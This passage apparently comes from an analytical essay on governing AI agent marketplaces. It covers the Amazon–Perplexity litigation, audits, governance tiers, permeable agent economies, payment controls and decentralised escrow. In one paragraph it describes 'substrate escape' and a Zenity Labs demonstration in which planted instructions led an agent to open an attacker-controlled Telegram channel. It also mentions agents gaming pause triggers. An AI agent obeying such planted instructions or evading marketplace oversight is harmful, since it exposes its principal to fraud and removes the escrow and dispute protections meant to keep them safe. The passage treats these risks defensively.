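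A judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the order never took effect because of the appeal. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under American hacking law. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions about where to click, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon and that the assistant is only a tool.

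The ruling is narrow, and an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the store directly might be treated differently. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. But it noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, as McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in a comment on the article that this could expose shoppers to legal claims.

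On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

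Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show shoppers more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes this and says it feared a "degraded shopping experience", FindLaw reports. Amazon could have both motives. An agent that hides what it is makes monitoring harder, and a store has good reason to worry about stolen passwords, but an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product also skips the advertisements.

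Besides its security complaints, Amazon says publicly that outside agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. On that view, Amazon could refuse an agent that met every security requirement. An ordinary shop may be entitled to do that, but a marketplace that claims to supervise trade fairly should publish its admission conditions, apply them to its own agents, and give reasons when it refuses an agent.

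### Audits, public records and separate judges

An outside auditor can check whether an operator follows its own rules, and can use agents to run some of the tests inexpensively. To test for favouritism, an auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of listings that are identical except that one carries the operator's brand and the other an independent seller's. If the operator's listing ranks higher in 560 pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor could also make test purchases, count the money in escrow and resubmit old disputes with the names changed. Traders or a regulator should choose the auditor, because one that the operator hires and can dismiss also has a conflict of interest.

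Public rules and records let everyone else check the operator's conduct too. An operator can publish a digital fingerprint of its log every hour, which would expose any later change to an entry. The fingerprint doesn't reveal anyone's purchases, but it can't show that the entries were true when they were made or that the operator recorded every event.

Publishing everything would cause new problems. Sellers' agents can use a live feed of rivals' prices to keep prices high without communicating. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits that pause trade when agents draw too heavily on a shared resource, and want the exact triggers kept secret so that agents can't game them. An operator could publish what a rule forbids, release price data late, and show the exact triggers only to the auditor.

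Separating the operator's roles helps with decisions that an audit would catch too late. The operator could write the rules and move the money while an independent body decides disputes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a full separation of powers for agents. One branch sets the rules for a task, another carries it out, and a third checks the result before anyone acts on it. Blockchain contracts would keep the branches apart.

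Ruan illustrates the design with a worked example of settling payments across borders, but the example doesn't show that the design would work in a real market. Ruan's foundation also promotes a token that the system would use, so it has an interest in the proposal. Formally separating the branches may not make them independent, because an investor with a large share of the tokens could influence both the rules and the judges if token holders governed more than one branch.

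### When competition rewards lax supervision

Traders who can leave have some protection against all of these abuses. Kollingbaum and Norman expected traders to compare the reputations of rival operators. Agents can do this much faster than people, and can list the same bike in ten marketplaces at once, so they depend less on any single operator.

But competition rewards only the supervision that traders can see. Suppose a strict marketplace spends 40 cents more per trade on checks than a lax one and adds this to its fee. The checks save buyers an average of 60 cents per trade, which leaves them 20 cents better off. Buyers who notice all their losses will therefore prefer the strict marketplace. Those who notice only a third of their losses will think the checks save 20 cents, and will move to the lax marketplace to avoid the 40-cent charge.

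The result also depends on who chooses the marketplace. Dishonest and colluding sellers prefer lax supervision. If sellers choose and buyers go where the selection is widest, a strict operator could lose trade because its rules work. Easy movement between marketplaces also weakens suspension, since a suspended seller can keep trading elsewhere.

Competition therefore works best alongside comparable figures on how much buyers lose in each marketplace. Those figures should come from an auditor's random investigations, not from complaints. Minimum legal standards could stop operators from removing the most basic protections in order to compete, and shared records of expelled principals would make suspension harder to escape. But if one operator expels an honest seller by mistake, shared records could shut that seller out of other marketplaces too, so they need an appeal process.

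### Three tiers of governance

A well-run marketplace still governs only the trade inside it. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute in Australia, divide agent systems into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that all the agents share:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, which deploys every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from |
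| Federated | Several organisations together, or a mediator whose terms they accept | The shared framework vouches for its members |
| Open | No central authority, only standards that agents' owners choose to adopt | Agents verify each claim, or don't trust it |

A supervised marketplace belongs in the federated tier, where the operator is the mediator. Each principal controls its own agent, and the operator controls the rules and the channels between agents. Project Deal fits the singular tier better, despite looking like a marketplace, because Anthropic deployed the agents on both sides. It is therefore weaker evidence about markets where strangers bring their own agents.

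An agent can move from the federated tier to the open one without its principal's approval. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. Suppose a seller's agent sends Rowan's agent a link and offers 10% off if they finish the deal there. If Rowan's agent follows the link, it loses the operator's escrow, records and dispute procedure. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a more serious version, using planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. Principals can reduce this risk by letting an agent connect only to approved services and by having it treat a link from another trader as text, not as an instruction.

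Honest traders also have a reason to leave. At 5%, the fee on a $65,000 order is $3,250, and a buyer and seller who have dealt with each other many times may no longer need escrow, so they could meet in the marketplace and do later business elsewhere. Traders are likely to move their largest and safest trades first, which would leave the operator with risky trades between strangers, the most expensive kind to supervise. A cap on the fee for large orders would help more than a ban on outside deals, because the operator can rarely detect them.

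### Open and sealed agent economies

Whether agents can leave a marketplace is part of a broader question of how closely their trade connects to everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets where agents trade a sandbox economy. It is permeable if it and the human economy affect each other, and impermeable if they don't. They also distinguish markets that somebody designed from those that form as people adopt agents. They expect that, without deliberate action, a large, permeable agent economy will emerge.

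Permeability is dangerous because a failure among agents can spread beyond them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one seller cuts its price slightly and a huge number of buyers' agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. If these sellers supply electricity or insurance, the swings affect people who have never used an agent.

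Sealing the agents off completely would prevent this, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully sealed market would be useless. Agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to get things like the bicycle Rowan wants. The researchers suggest partial barriers instead, such as a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange into ordinary money.

An operator could build such a barrier itself. Suppose agents trade in credits, and the operator lets all traders together convert at most $50,000 of credits into dollars each day. If a software fault lets one agent collect $1 million in credits overnight, at least $950,000 is still inside the marketplace in the morning, and the operator can reverse those transfers. The limit also makes honest sellers wait longer for their money.

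Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls, so no operator can make the whole agent economy less permeable on its own. If one marketplace delays withdrawals, sellers can move to another that doesn't. Competition creates the same problem for other kinds of supervision.

### Payment systems as a checkpoint

Trade outside a marketplace usually still involves a payment. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but is giving a personal view, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that this gives authorities a way to control agents wherever they trade. Payments are measurable, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies, which can see and refuse them. Governments already use these companies to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering.

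Denton lists several possible controls. Authorities could require owners to register wallets that agents control, limit how much agents spend from those wallets or what they buy, and have payment companies report unusual activity. They could also prepare ways to cut off agents in an emergency. Authorities could relax these controls if the risks turned out to be small.

This would help with some of the gaps a marketplace leaves. A payment company could stop a banned principal from collecting money anywhere on its network, or limit what a faulty agent could spend overnight. But payment records alone wouldn't show that a bike's brakes were worn, or that three dealers had agreed on a price.

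It also has to know which payments come from agents. Most agent purchases at ordinary stores in late November went through the same web forms that people use. An agent that uses its owner's card on such a form may look just like the owner, so a rule for registered agent wallets wouldn't apply. Spending limits on the owner's card would still work, and so would requiring agents to identify themselves.

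Direct transfers between crypto wallets are harder to control because they don't go through a bank. But Denton argues that most important economic activity still uses ordinary money, so agents must eventually use an exchange that can check them. The small value of x402 payments supports this for now.

Many crypto payments use stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, and the issuer can often freeze these tokens even before anyone cashes out. In 2022, Circle froze its stablecoin USDC at addresses linked to Tornado Cash after the American government sanctioned the service. However, an agent can move money through many new wallets before an issuer reacts, and coins such as ether have no issuer to freeze them.

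As Denton notes, "enforcement need not be perfect". If an exchange refuses a cheat's coins and the cheat has to sell them privately at a 20% discount, a $100 fraud brings in only $80. That deters some fraud, much as a small fine would. The exchange loses this deterrent effect if agents can spend what they earn without converting it, for example by buying computing power with crypto. Its enforcement fails completely when agents swap services without using money.

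### Marketplaces without an operator

Supporters of decentralised protocols see the operator itself as the problem and would replace it with public code on a blockchain. The code would hold the escrow, so no operator could take it, provided that nobody has a secret way to withdraw the money. Anyone could read the rules, and nobody could quietly change the record or refuse an agent because it belongs to a competitor. This is a serious answer to Evolution's theft and to the complaints about Amazon.

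The code works well for a known file, since it can check the file's fingerprint itself. But a blockchain can't observe a bicycle, so the code has to rely on somebody's report about the brakes, even if that report is false. Ruan's design therefore sends difficult cases to a judicial body. Paid or volunteer juries are another option, but all of these bring back the need to trust somebody's judgment.

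People also have to decide what to do when the code is wrong. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, to take ether worth more than $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to change the blockchain so that investors could recover their money. Those who objected kept running the original version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. The refund depended on broad agreement to overrule the code, which a small marketplace for agents could hardly expect to get for its own traders.

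Decentralisation can still reduce any one judge's power. The buyer and seller can name a judge in each contract and give that judge, instead of an operator, the third key to the money. Traders could then replace a biased judge without leaving the marketplace, which is much harder when one company runs everything. Someone would still have to keep banned principals from returning and look for collusion across many contracts, because a judge who sees only one sale at a time can't do either.
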